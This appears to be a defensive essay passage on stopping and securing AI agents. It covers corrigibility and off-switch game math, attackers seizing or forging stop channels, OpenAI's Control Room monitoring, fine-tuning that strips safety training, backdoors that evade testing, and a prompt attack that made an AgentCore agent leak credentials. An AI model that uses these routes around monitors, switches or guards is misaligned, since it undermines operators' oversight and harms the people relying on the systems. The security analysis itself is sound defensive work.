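These robots stopped too readily. AI safety researchers have mostly worried about the opposite, an agent that resists being stopped. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. It must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair a broken safety measure, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. Any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

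An agent that maximises some quantity can resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it can usually collect more of that quantity by continuing to run. Soares and colleagues studied this with a simple model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a button or don't, and the agent acts again. They wanted the agent to shut down when the button is pressed, and to have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Within these limits, it should do its ordinary job.

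The difficulty is in the payoffs. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of value from continuing its work and receives *s* units for shutting down when told. If it can lower the chance of a press by δ, it gains roughly

δ × (10 − *s*)

If *s* is below 10, the agent gains by hiding its faults or disabling the button. If *s* is above 10, it gains by getting someone to press the button, possibly by doing harm. Setting *s* to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to repair the button or protect it from an attacker. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their conditions.

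In their model, the programmers press the shutdown button. An agent that met every condition would shut down just as promptly for an attacker who gained access to the button.

### Why deferring to a person can pay

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason for an agent to want its off switch to work. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The robot aims to do what is good for that person but is uncertain about *U*. It can act at once, which is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the robot's beliefs; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

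Suppose the person knows *U* and chooses rationally. If *U* is positive, she lets the robot proceed and the result is worth *U*. If *U* is negative, she switches it off and the result is worth 0. In every case the result is max(*U*, 0), so before the robot knows *U*, waiting is worth

E[max(*U*, 0)]

Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. Therefore

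E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the person. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, because it can learn the sign from the person's decision.

In an example with invented numbers, the agent at the tank proposes an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. An honest operator who knows whether the action is good or harmful allows it only when it is good, so deferring to that operator is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

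The advantage of deferring depends on the operator's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer a big red off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. If the operator at the tank decides correctly with probability *p* in either case, deference is worth 10*p* − 4. It beats acting alone only if *p* is above 0.6.

For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

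Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| *P*(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the action proceed, π′ is its slope, and *P*(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A sensible person is more likely to allow better actions, so the slope is positive on average and greater uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait.

Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that ignores good evidence about what people want is less useful to them. The result also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the person at the switch. If it has other sources of information, it may do better by disabling the switch, learning what it can and then deciding for itself.

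### When an attacker holds the switch

The game does not guarantee that the person at the switch is the operator. An attacker who wants to cause harm would allow worse actions more often. The slope π′ is then negative, so Δ is also negative, and greater uncertainty tends to make deference worse.

In the tank example, the damage depends on what the attacker can do with the channel:

| Who controls the switch | What goes ahead | Value of deferring |
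|---|---|---|
| Honest operator | Only the good action | 6 |
| Attacker who blocks every stop | Both | 2 |
| Attacker who always forges a stop | Neither | 0 |
| Attacker who permits only the harmful case | Only the harmful action | −4 |

Blocking every stop leaves the agent no worse off than if it had acted alone. The most damaging attacker has to know which case is harmful and be able both to forge stops and to block them. If *c* is the probability that he has captured the switch, deferring is worth

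6(1 − *c*) − 4*c* = 6 − 10*c*

This falls below 2, the value of acting alone, when *c* exceeds 0.4. If the attacker can only forge stops, deferring is worth 6(1 − *c*), so acting alone is better only when *c* exceeds two-thirds.

If an agent ignores its switch whenever it thinks an attacker has probably captured it, attackers can use that policy to block genuine stops. The agent has to estimate *c* from evidence that an attacker may control, and a forged warning that someone has captured the switch can raise that estimate. The attacker then needs access only to something the agent reads, not to the switch.

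The threshold also depends on the agent's confidence in its own plan. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10. It would then expect 9.8 from acting alone, 9.9 from deferring to the operator and −0.1 from deferring to the attacker, so it would ignore the switch if it thought the chance of capture was above 1%. An agent that is wrongly confident because of false readings or bad training would use the same threshold, even though that is when the operator most needs the switch.

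The operator can reduce *c*, the chance of capture, however. In the first example, lowering it from 30% to 5% raises the value of deference from 3 to 5.5, while an agent that ignored the switch would get 2 in both cases. The better policy is to obey the stop, report the suspicion through another channel and let people investigate. The agent can still refuse an action it believes to be harmful, even if the person at the switch permits it, because a switch can stop actions without having the power to compel them.

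Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, similarly requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around their rules. The draft should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). If the training works, the models won't resist a stop command that reaches them, but the system around the model still has to deliver the command and check who sent it.

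### Who may stop and who may restart

That system could accept stops from many people but restarts from only a few. If any of ten people can stop the agent through separate channels, an attacker has to block all ten channels to keep it running. The attacker can still halt it by forging a single stop, but in the tank example this lowers the value only to 0, not to −4, because the honest operators can still prevent the harmful action. A restart is more dangerous because it can release that action, so it makes sense to require strong proof of identity for a restart, and perhaps the approval of two people.

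The system will then stop more often than it needs to. If a false stop arrives on average once per hour of running time and each restart takes half an hour, the system runs only two-thirds of the time. Near Szczecin, traffic took about two and a half hours to resume. A system that is easy to stop therefore needs a quick restart procedure and a record of who sent each stop, so that its operators can trace the false ones.

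Each additional party that can stop a system gives attackers another target. In August 2026, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website. A government's switch would need to be protected as carefully as the developers' own.

#### Authentication

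Requiring a cryptographic proof of identity would keep out most pranksters, but it can also make genuine stops fail. A radio may have an expired key, or a worker who sees the danger may not have a key at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a railway has ten genuine emergencies a year and that authentication would cause 1% of emergency stops to fail. If a failed stop costs a thousand times as much as a false one, those failures cost as much each year as

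10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 false stops

Authentication is worthwhile only if it prevents more than that. Poland had about that many trains stopped or delayed in one weekend, but that weekend was unusual.

A railway could also obey an unauthenticated stop at once and let it lapse unless an authenticated message confirms it within two minutes. This limits the disruption a prankster can cause, but an attacker who can block the confirmation can turn a genuine emergency stop into a short pause. Authentication of any kind also fails against an attacker who has stolen an operator's credentials.

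A robot that listens to people has to check speech before the words reach the model. Steinberg and Gal suggest identifying the speaker's voice during transcription and recommend safety classifiers outside the language model, but they tested neither. In their experiments, false warnings stopped the robot least often when the operator gave orders through a separate text channel. With all phrases and instructions combined, the rate was 2% to 4% with the text channel and 5% to 14% when the orders, like the warnings, arrived as audio.

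#### Hard-wired cut-offs

A hard-wired cut-off stops a machine without sending the agent a message. For example, a button on a robot arm can open the circuit that powers its motors, so the agent can't override the stop and a distant attacker can't forge it. Someone standing next to the robot can still press the button maliciously, but that stops only one machine, whereas the radio signal in Poland could stop many trains at once.

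The button also has to be within someone's reach, which makes it a poor remedy for a robot working alone at night. An AI agent in a distant data centre has no motors to switch off, but the operators of the tank could install a switch that disconnects the agent from the controller. The agent would keep running but could no longer change the setpoint. The controller would keep holding the last setpoint it received, so somebody would still have to check that this setpoint was safe.

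#### Permission that runs out

None of this helps if an attacker blocks the stop command. The usual solution is to let the system run only while someone keeps renewing its permission. If a renewal doesn't arrive, the system stops, so jamming the channel halts it.

OpenAI applies this principle to its research models. Its *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) explains how the system works in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identity to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't.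 The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

If Control Room fails, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. An attacker therefore can't free the models from its control by disabling it, but one successful attack could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. Refusing all requests during an outage is sensible for research that can wait, but not for an agent that balances a power grid.

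The effect of a 35-second delay depends on the task. The level in the tank can rise by 5 cm a minute at most, so it would gain at most about 3 cm. A software agent might send many messages in the same time. Halting the model also doesn't undo its earlier actions. If its last command opened the inlet valve, the valve stays open until something else closes it.

### Stopping systems that cannot halt

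The off-switch game gives stopping a value of 0, which is reasonable for a system that can stand still but not for an aircraft in flight. Suppose stopping in the earlier example meant cutting the engines and crashing, at a value of −20. An honest operator would never use the switch, because even the harmful action, at −10, is better than a crash. The switch would add nothing to the value of 2 the agent gets by acting alone, and it would give an attacker a way to crash the aircraft.

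Now suppose that "stop" means landing at the nearest suitable airfield, with a value of −1. Deference to an honest operator is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5.6

and a forged stop costs only a diversion. Designers can therefore do much to make a switch safe by choosing what it does. Soares and colleagues left this problem aside, noting that it is difficult in its own right to define a safe shutdown.

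The right state depends on the system. On an aircraft with a crew, a stop can disconnect the automatic system and hand control to the pilots, if they are ready to take over. For the tank, a stop should close the inlet valve, unless the tank supplies fire hoses and running dry is the greater danger. A software agent halfway through moving money between two accounts should either finish the transfer or reverse it, because halting there could leave the money in neither account.

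The safe state should also not depend on the channel under attack. Many drones fly home when they lose their connection, but if a drone relies on GPS to get there, an attacker who spoofs the GPS signal may be able to choose where it ends up. Landing on the spot requires less information about position, but the drone could be above a crowd or open water. Designers can give the drone several fallbacks and have it choose one based on which sensors still agree, but an attacker who can falsify the sensor readings can influence that choice.

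## Compromised updates, credentials and model weights

An attacker who can replace the software an agent runs on doesn't need to deceive the agent or send it orders. At the tank, the attacker could install a new program on the controller to change how it responds to the gauge reading, or install new weights to change what the agent refuses to do. The operator can't simply close the update channel, because it also delivers repairs. Access to the channel usually depends on a password, a cryptographic key or an access token, so attackers often try to obtain those first.

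### Wrecked controllers at Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, attributes all the attacks to a single group and compares them to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

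Each farm feeds power into the grid through a normally unstaffed substation, which the regional grid company monitors and commands remotely through an on-site controller. The attackers got in through a device that served as both the firewall and the entry point for remote maintenance. At every farm, this device was exposed to the internet and let users log in with only a password. The attackers wiped the devices' records, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they had logged in. CERT Polska notes that the industry often reuses accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have given access to several farms.

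| Equipment | What it does | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Substation controllers from two makers | Carry reports and remote commands | Loaded corrupt firmware (built-in software) on one make, so that it restarted endlessly; deleted the other's files |
| Protection relays, in two cases | Detect and isolate electrical faults | Deleted essential files, so that the relays shut down and could not restart |
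| Local display computers, at some farms | Show the state of the substation | Destroyed their data |
| Converters for older serial connections, at every farm | Link equipment to the network | Reset them and made them unreachable |

The attackers used factory-set or default passwords on all four kinds of equipment. Some farms had given their display computers a different administrator password. The attackers tried to break it, failed, and left those computers undamaged.

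The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating power. The wrecked controllers only carried reports and commands, and turbines and solar panels can produce power without either. CERT Polska warns, however, that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, so the farms' design doesn't fully explain why the power stayed on. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid that day.

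At the large heat and power plant, security software detected and blocked the data-wiping program. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but the operators responded quickly and the heating stayed on. The attackers had reached the plant through a private mobile network, which should have kept strangers out. The network's settings let any of its devices communicate with any other, and CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland.

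A check of the firmware's digital signature could have rejected the corrupt files. Of the four firmware versions on the affected controllers of that make, only the newest could perform the check, and none of the owners had switched it on. Even if they had, attackers could have bypassed it through a known flaw, which the manufacturer fixed in a later version than any of the farms had installed. An operator who refuses all updates to keep out malicious ones also leaves flaws like this one unfixed.

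Firmware that works but reports false values would have been harder to notice than firmware that breaks the controller. It would also have been much harder to write. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant to do something similar. Default passwords make it easy for either kind of attacker to get in. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reproduces an alert in which American agencies advise operators to change them immediately and to require suppliers to enforce the change in future.

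### A destructive instruction in an official release

In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive instruction into a public release of Amazon Q Developer, an extension that adds an AI coding assistant to a popular code editor. According to a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division (AWS, 2025), the attacker used an access token for the extension's open-source repository to add code, which the release process automatically included in version 1.84.0.

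According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, the added code ran whenever someone started the extension. It was meant to call Q's command-line agent, but the call failed because of a syntax error. AWS says the code therefore changed nothing in its services or its customers' systems. The company replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code and issued version 1.85.0.

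The release process did not stop the instruction, which failed to reach the agent only because the attacker made a programming mistake. The incident therefore doesn't show whether a well-trained model would have refused the instruction. It is better evidence about trust in suppliers, because the release came from Amazon through the usual channel. A customer who checked its origin before installing it would have found nothing wrong.

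### One agent's credentials, many agents' secrets

Software agents need their own credentials to read files, call services and reach other agents. Suppose the company that owns the tank runs two agents on the same cloud platform. One chats with the public about deliveries, and the other sets the tank's level and talks only to staff. If both hold the same broad permissions, a stranger who hijacks the first can reach the second.

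In October 2026, Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, reported that a single prompt had been enough to take over all the agents in one customer account and region on AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the attack spread. Each agent runs in its own isolated virtual machine, where a local service supplies it with temporary credentials. The researchers built a simple agent and asked it in a chat to fetch those credentials and send them out, which it did. The credentials also worked outside the platform.

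By default, one agent's credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the region. The researchers could download other agents' code, call internal agents, read private conversations and retrieve keys to connected services. They could also write to other agents' memories, and those changes remain after the stolen credentials expire.

AWS disputes that this is a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesman called the findings "expected and documented behavior". AWS also stressed that access to another customer's account needs explicit authorisation, according to Eswar (2026) in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*. AWS's guidance also recommends giving an agent no more permissions than its users have, which would mean almost none for a public chatbot.

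AWS's *Runtime security best practices* does warn that any code or actor inside an agent's virtual machine can obtain its credentials, and tells customers to limit permissions carefully. Nobody broke through the isolation between virtual machines. However, the default permissions were far wider than a single agent needed, and many customers probably keep them. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately found that the default policy let an agent download the packaged software of any other agent in the same account.

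Zenity reported the broad default permissions on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS made the credentials harder to extract from newly deployed agents, but Zenity found the default permissions unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September, AWS had changed them, and an agent with default permissions could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or fetch stored secrets.

A short calculation shows why shared permissions matter so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 20 agents and that an attacker has an independent 1% chance of hijacking each one. With separate permissions, his chance of reaching the agent at the tank is 1%. If any agent's credentials open all the others, it is

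1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Even if the agent at the tank is the best protected of the 20, the result hardly changes, because the attacker can start with the weakest. Customers can also recreate the problem by running several agents on one machine in their own account. AWS says any of those agents can then read the credentials of all the others.

### Why safety training does not bind whoever holds the weights

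In Siu and colleagues' formula, the agent draws each action from a model *f*. When *f* is trained to refuse harmful requests, those refusals exist only in its weights and don't protect the file that stores them from being changed. Someone who can write to that file can train the model further with a different target or edit the weights directly, and the model will then act according to the new weights.

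Undoing safety training usually takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. Safety training mostly changes when a model uses its abilities and leaves the abilities in place, so an attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything new. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by how much retraining a model can undergo before the unwanted behaviour returns.

Removing the safety training from most models appears to take little effort. *When agents lose their instincts*, a security vendor's blog post by Leung, relays Microsoft research in which further training on a single prompt removed the safety training of 15 language models. Doing this requires holding a model's weights or being able to fine-tune it, meaning train it further on chosen data, so a person who can only chat with the model couldn't do it.

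When the danger lies in a model's knowledge, developers can make the model considerably harder to retrain for misuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material, more than ten times the resistance achieved by earlier methods applied after the main training. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

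This method doesn't transfer well to an agent that runs equipment. The agent at the tank has to know how to raise the level to do its job, and only its dispositions keep it from raising the level too far. An attacker would need the same knowledge that the operator needs, so no developer can filter it out without also taking it from the operator.

An attacker's options also depend on whether he can read the weights or write to them. If he steals a copy, the agent at the tank still runs the original, but he can test attacks on the copy for as long as he likes, then try only the successful ones on the real agent. If he can write to the weights file on the operator's server, he can replace the agent outright. When the operator rents the model over the internet, that file is on the supplier's machines, and the operator depends on the supplier to protect it.

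### Backdoors that testing misses

An attacker who made the agent obviously malicious would soon lose it, because the operator would notice and restore the old file. A backdoor avoids this. It is a hidden rule that makes a model behave normally until some chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its input. If *f* is the original model and *g* the altered one, then

*g*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) for every input *x* without the trigger

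With the trigger, *g* does what the attacker trained it to do.

Ordinary testing is weak against this. If a random test input contains the trigger with probability *q*, the chance that *N* tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ ≈ *Nq*, when *Nq* is small

A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting a trigger that appears in one in a billion inputs. Such testing works well for accidental faults, because a fault that rare will seldom appear in operation either. But an attacker can supply the trigger at any time.

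*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated backdoors in vision-language-action models, a class of robot model that includes OpenVLA and π₀. The attack succeeded almost every time the trigger was present, and the robots performed their tasks about as well as before when it was absent. The backdoor also survived further training, which matters because buyers often fine-tune a robot model for a particular arm or workshop. The tests used standard research benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed in a working factory, but they show that a model can score well on ordinary tasks and still contain a backdoor.

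An attacker who can write some of a model's training data may not need access to its weights. Mixing in plenty of good data might reduce the harm from a small amount of bad data, but it could also help the attacker by giving the model something to contrast with the bad examples.

The contrast might teach the model to behave badly only when the trigger appears. If so, the share of suspicious examples in a dataset is a poor measure of its danger, and a developer who finds two datasets safe separately can't assume that they are safe together.

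Backdoors of this kind are a problem even when the supplier is trusted, because a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will test, approve and distribute the model in good faith.

### What signatures and other checks prove

Engineers have several ways to protect the path from a developer to a running machine. They prove different things, and none of them proves that the software is safe:

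| Measure | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with the private key approved exactly this file | The key is secret, and the device checks every file |
| Attestation | A particular machine started with particular software | The hardware is sound, and its measurements include everything that matters |
| Reproducible build | The finished program came from the published source code | Somebody competent has read the source code |
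| Split credentials | No single login was enough to make the change | The logins don't share a weakness |

To sign a file, the publisher first computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The publisher combines the hash with a secret private key to produce the signature. A device that has the matching public key can then run the check

Verify(public key, hash of file, signature)

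which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed that exact file. The corrupt firmware in Poland should have failed such a check. The altered release of Amazon Q would have passed if Amazon's release process had signed it, and so would a model whose developer had unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. A signature shows who approved a file, not that the file is safe. It doesn't show that the file is current either. An old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, so the device also needs a record of the lowest version it may install.

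A signature check normally happens when a file arrives, and somebody could change the file later. Attestation deals with this by measuring what a machine actually starts. A protected chip keeps a running value *m*. As each component loads, from the first start-up code to the agent's program, the chip updates it:

*m*ₖ = *H*(*m*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *H*(component *k*))

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. A change to any component changes every later value of *m*, and software that loads afterwards can't restore the expected value. A verifier sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the final *m*. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer, much as a watermark exposes a recording of old sensor readings.

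For an AI agent, the measurement has to include the program, the weights, the standing instructions and the list of tools. If it had included Grok's standing instructions, outsiders could have compared the instructions in use with a published copy. But attestation covers only the moment of measurement. An agent that reads a hostile email an hour later is still running the approved software with the approved weights, as Zenity's test agent was when it disclosed its credentials.

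Reproducible builds address the step between source code and finished program. Several people compile the same source code on separate machines and compare the results bit by bit. If an attacker had altered only the publisher's build machine, the publisher's file would differ from the others. This comparison would not have exposed the change to Amazon Q, because the attacker had put his code into the public source, and everyone who compiled it would have got the same malicious program. Reproducible builds might still have helped someone find the code sooner, since reviewers could have read the source knowing that it matched the release.

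The method is much harder to apply to weights. Training a large model costs far too much to repeat as a check, and two runs on the same data can differ slightly because parallel computers may add numbers in different orders. Developers can instead sign the training data and the intermediate versions of the model, so that an investigator can at least trace where a change came in. If the training data was poisoned, even an exact repeat of the training would reproduce the backdoor.

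Splitting credentials limits what an attacker can do with one stolen login. Credentials can be split by machine, as in Poland, where the display computers that survived had different passwords, or by step, so that one person writes an update and another releases it. A second approver for Amazon Q would have had to approve the change made with the stolen token before it reached the public, but would have caught the added code only by reading carefully. Approvals are separate only if an attacker has to break in more than once to get them all. Two managers who can both reset their passwords through the same help desk don't provide separate approvals, just as three gauges on one network switch don't provide separate readings.

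The operator of the tank could require two signatures on any new weights, have the server attest to the agent each morning, and give the agent a login that works only for the tank. These measures would have stopped most of the attacks in this section, but not the backdoor that the model's supplier didn't know about. The operator still needs a limit that doesn't depend on the model, such as the controller's fixed range of setpoints, to protect against that backdoor.

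### What three defences take for granted

AWS similarly recommends fixed controls outside the model on an agent's tools, operations and data, and writes that manipulating the model can't bypass them. That is true if the model can't change the controls, but an attacker who manipulates the model can still use any permission the controls allow. In Zenity's demonstration, the researchers mostly used permissions that the default settings granted.

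Three of the defences described earlier also put their controls outside the agent's model, but each trusts something different. CaMeL has a planner write a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it. AIRGuard checks every proposed action on its way to a tool. Son's *Governed MCP* puts a similar check in the core of the operating system. The table works out from these designs what an attacker would gain by compromising each part:

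| What the attacker controls | CaMeL | AIRGuard | Governed MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Can supply false values but can't add steps to the plan | Can mislead the agent; the guard still checks its actions | Can mislead the agent; the system still checks its tool calls |
| The agent's weights | Can write a harmful plan, within the security policy | Can misuse any action the guard allows | Can misuse any tool call the check allows |
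| Trusted instructions or policy | Can authorise harm | Can authorise harm | Can authorise harm |
| The program that runs the agent | Can replace the interpreter | May be able to go around the guard | Still faces the check, except on unguarded paths |
| The operating system | Can remove the protection | Can remove the protection | Can remove the protection |

CaMeL gives the strongest guarantee against planted text, but it depends more on trustworthy weights than its design might suggest. A phrase in an ordinary request, such as a customer's name, could trigger a backdoor in the planner even if the planner never sees an attacker's document. The interpreter would run the resulting plan, and the security policy would be the only barrier left. A backdoor in the reader would do less harm, since the reader has no tools.

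AIRGuard depends less on the agent's model, because it checks each action against the user's task regardless of why the model proposed it. Its weak point is the serving system, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. Qin and colleagues assume that every tool call goes through the guard, but an attacker who can update the serving system, or who steals credentials that work elsewhere, can bypass the guard without altering it. AgentCore's credentials worked on the researchers' own computer, so a guard that monitored only the agent's tools would not have detected what the researchers did next.

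*Governed MCP* moves the check into the operating system, where the agent's program can't alter it. This protects the check against a compromised serving system but makes operating system updates more valuable to an attacker. The design also relies on model weights, because most of its accuracy came from a language model that judged the meaning of each call. An attacker who altered that model to approve every call could leave the agent constrained by little more than the fixed rules, while every component still appeared to be running.

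An operator could combine the designs by putting a check in the operating system beneath a planner that never reads outside text. An attacker would then have to compromise both the planner and the check, unless the two get their updates from the same supplier or their policy from the same file.
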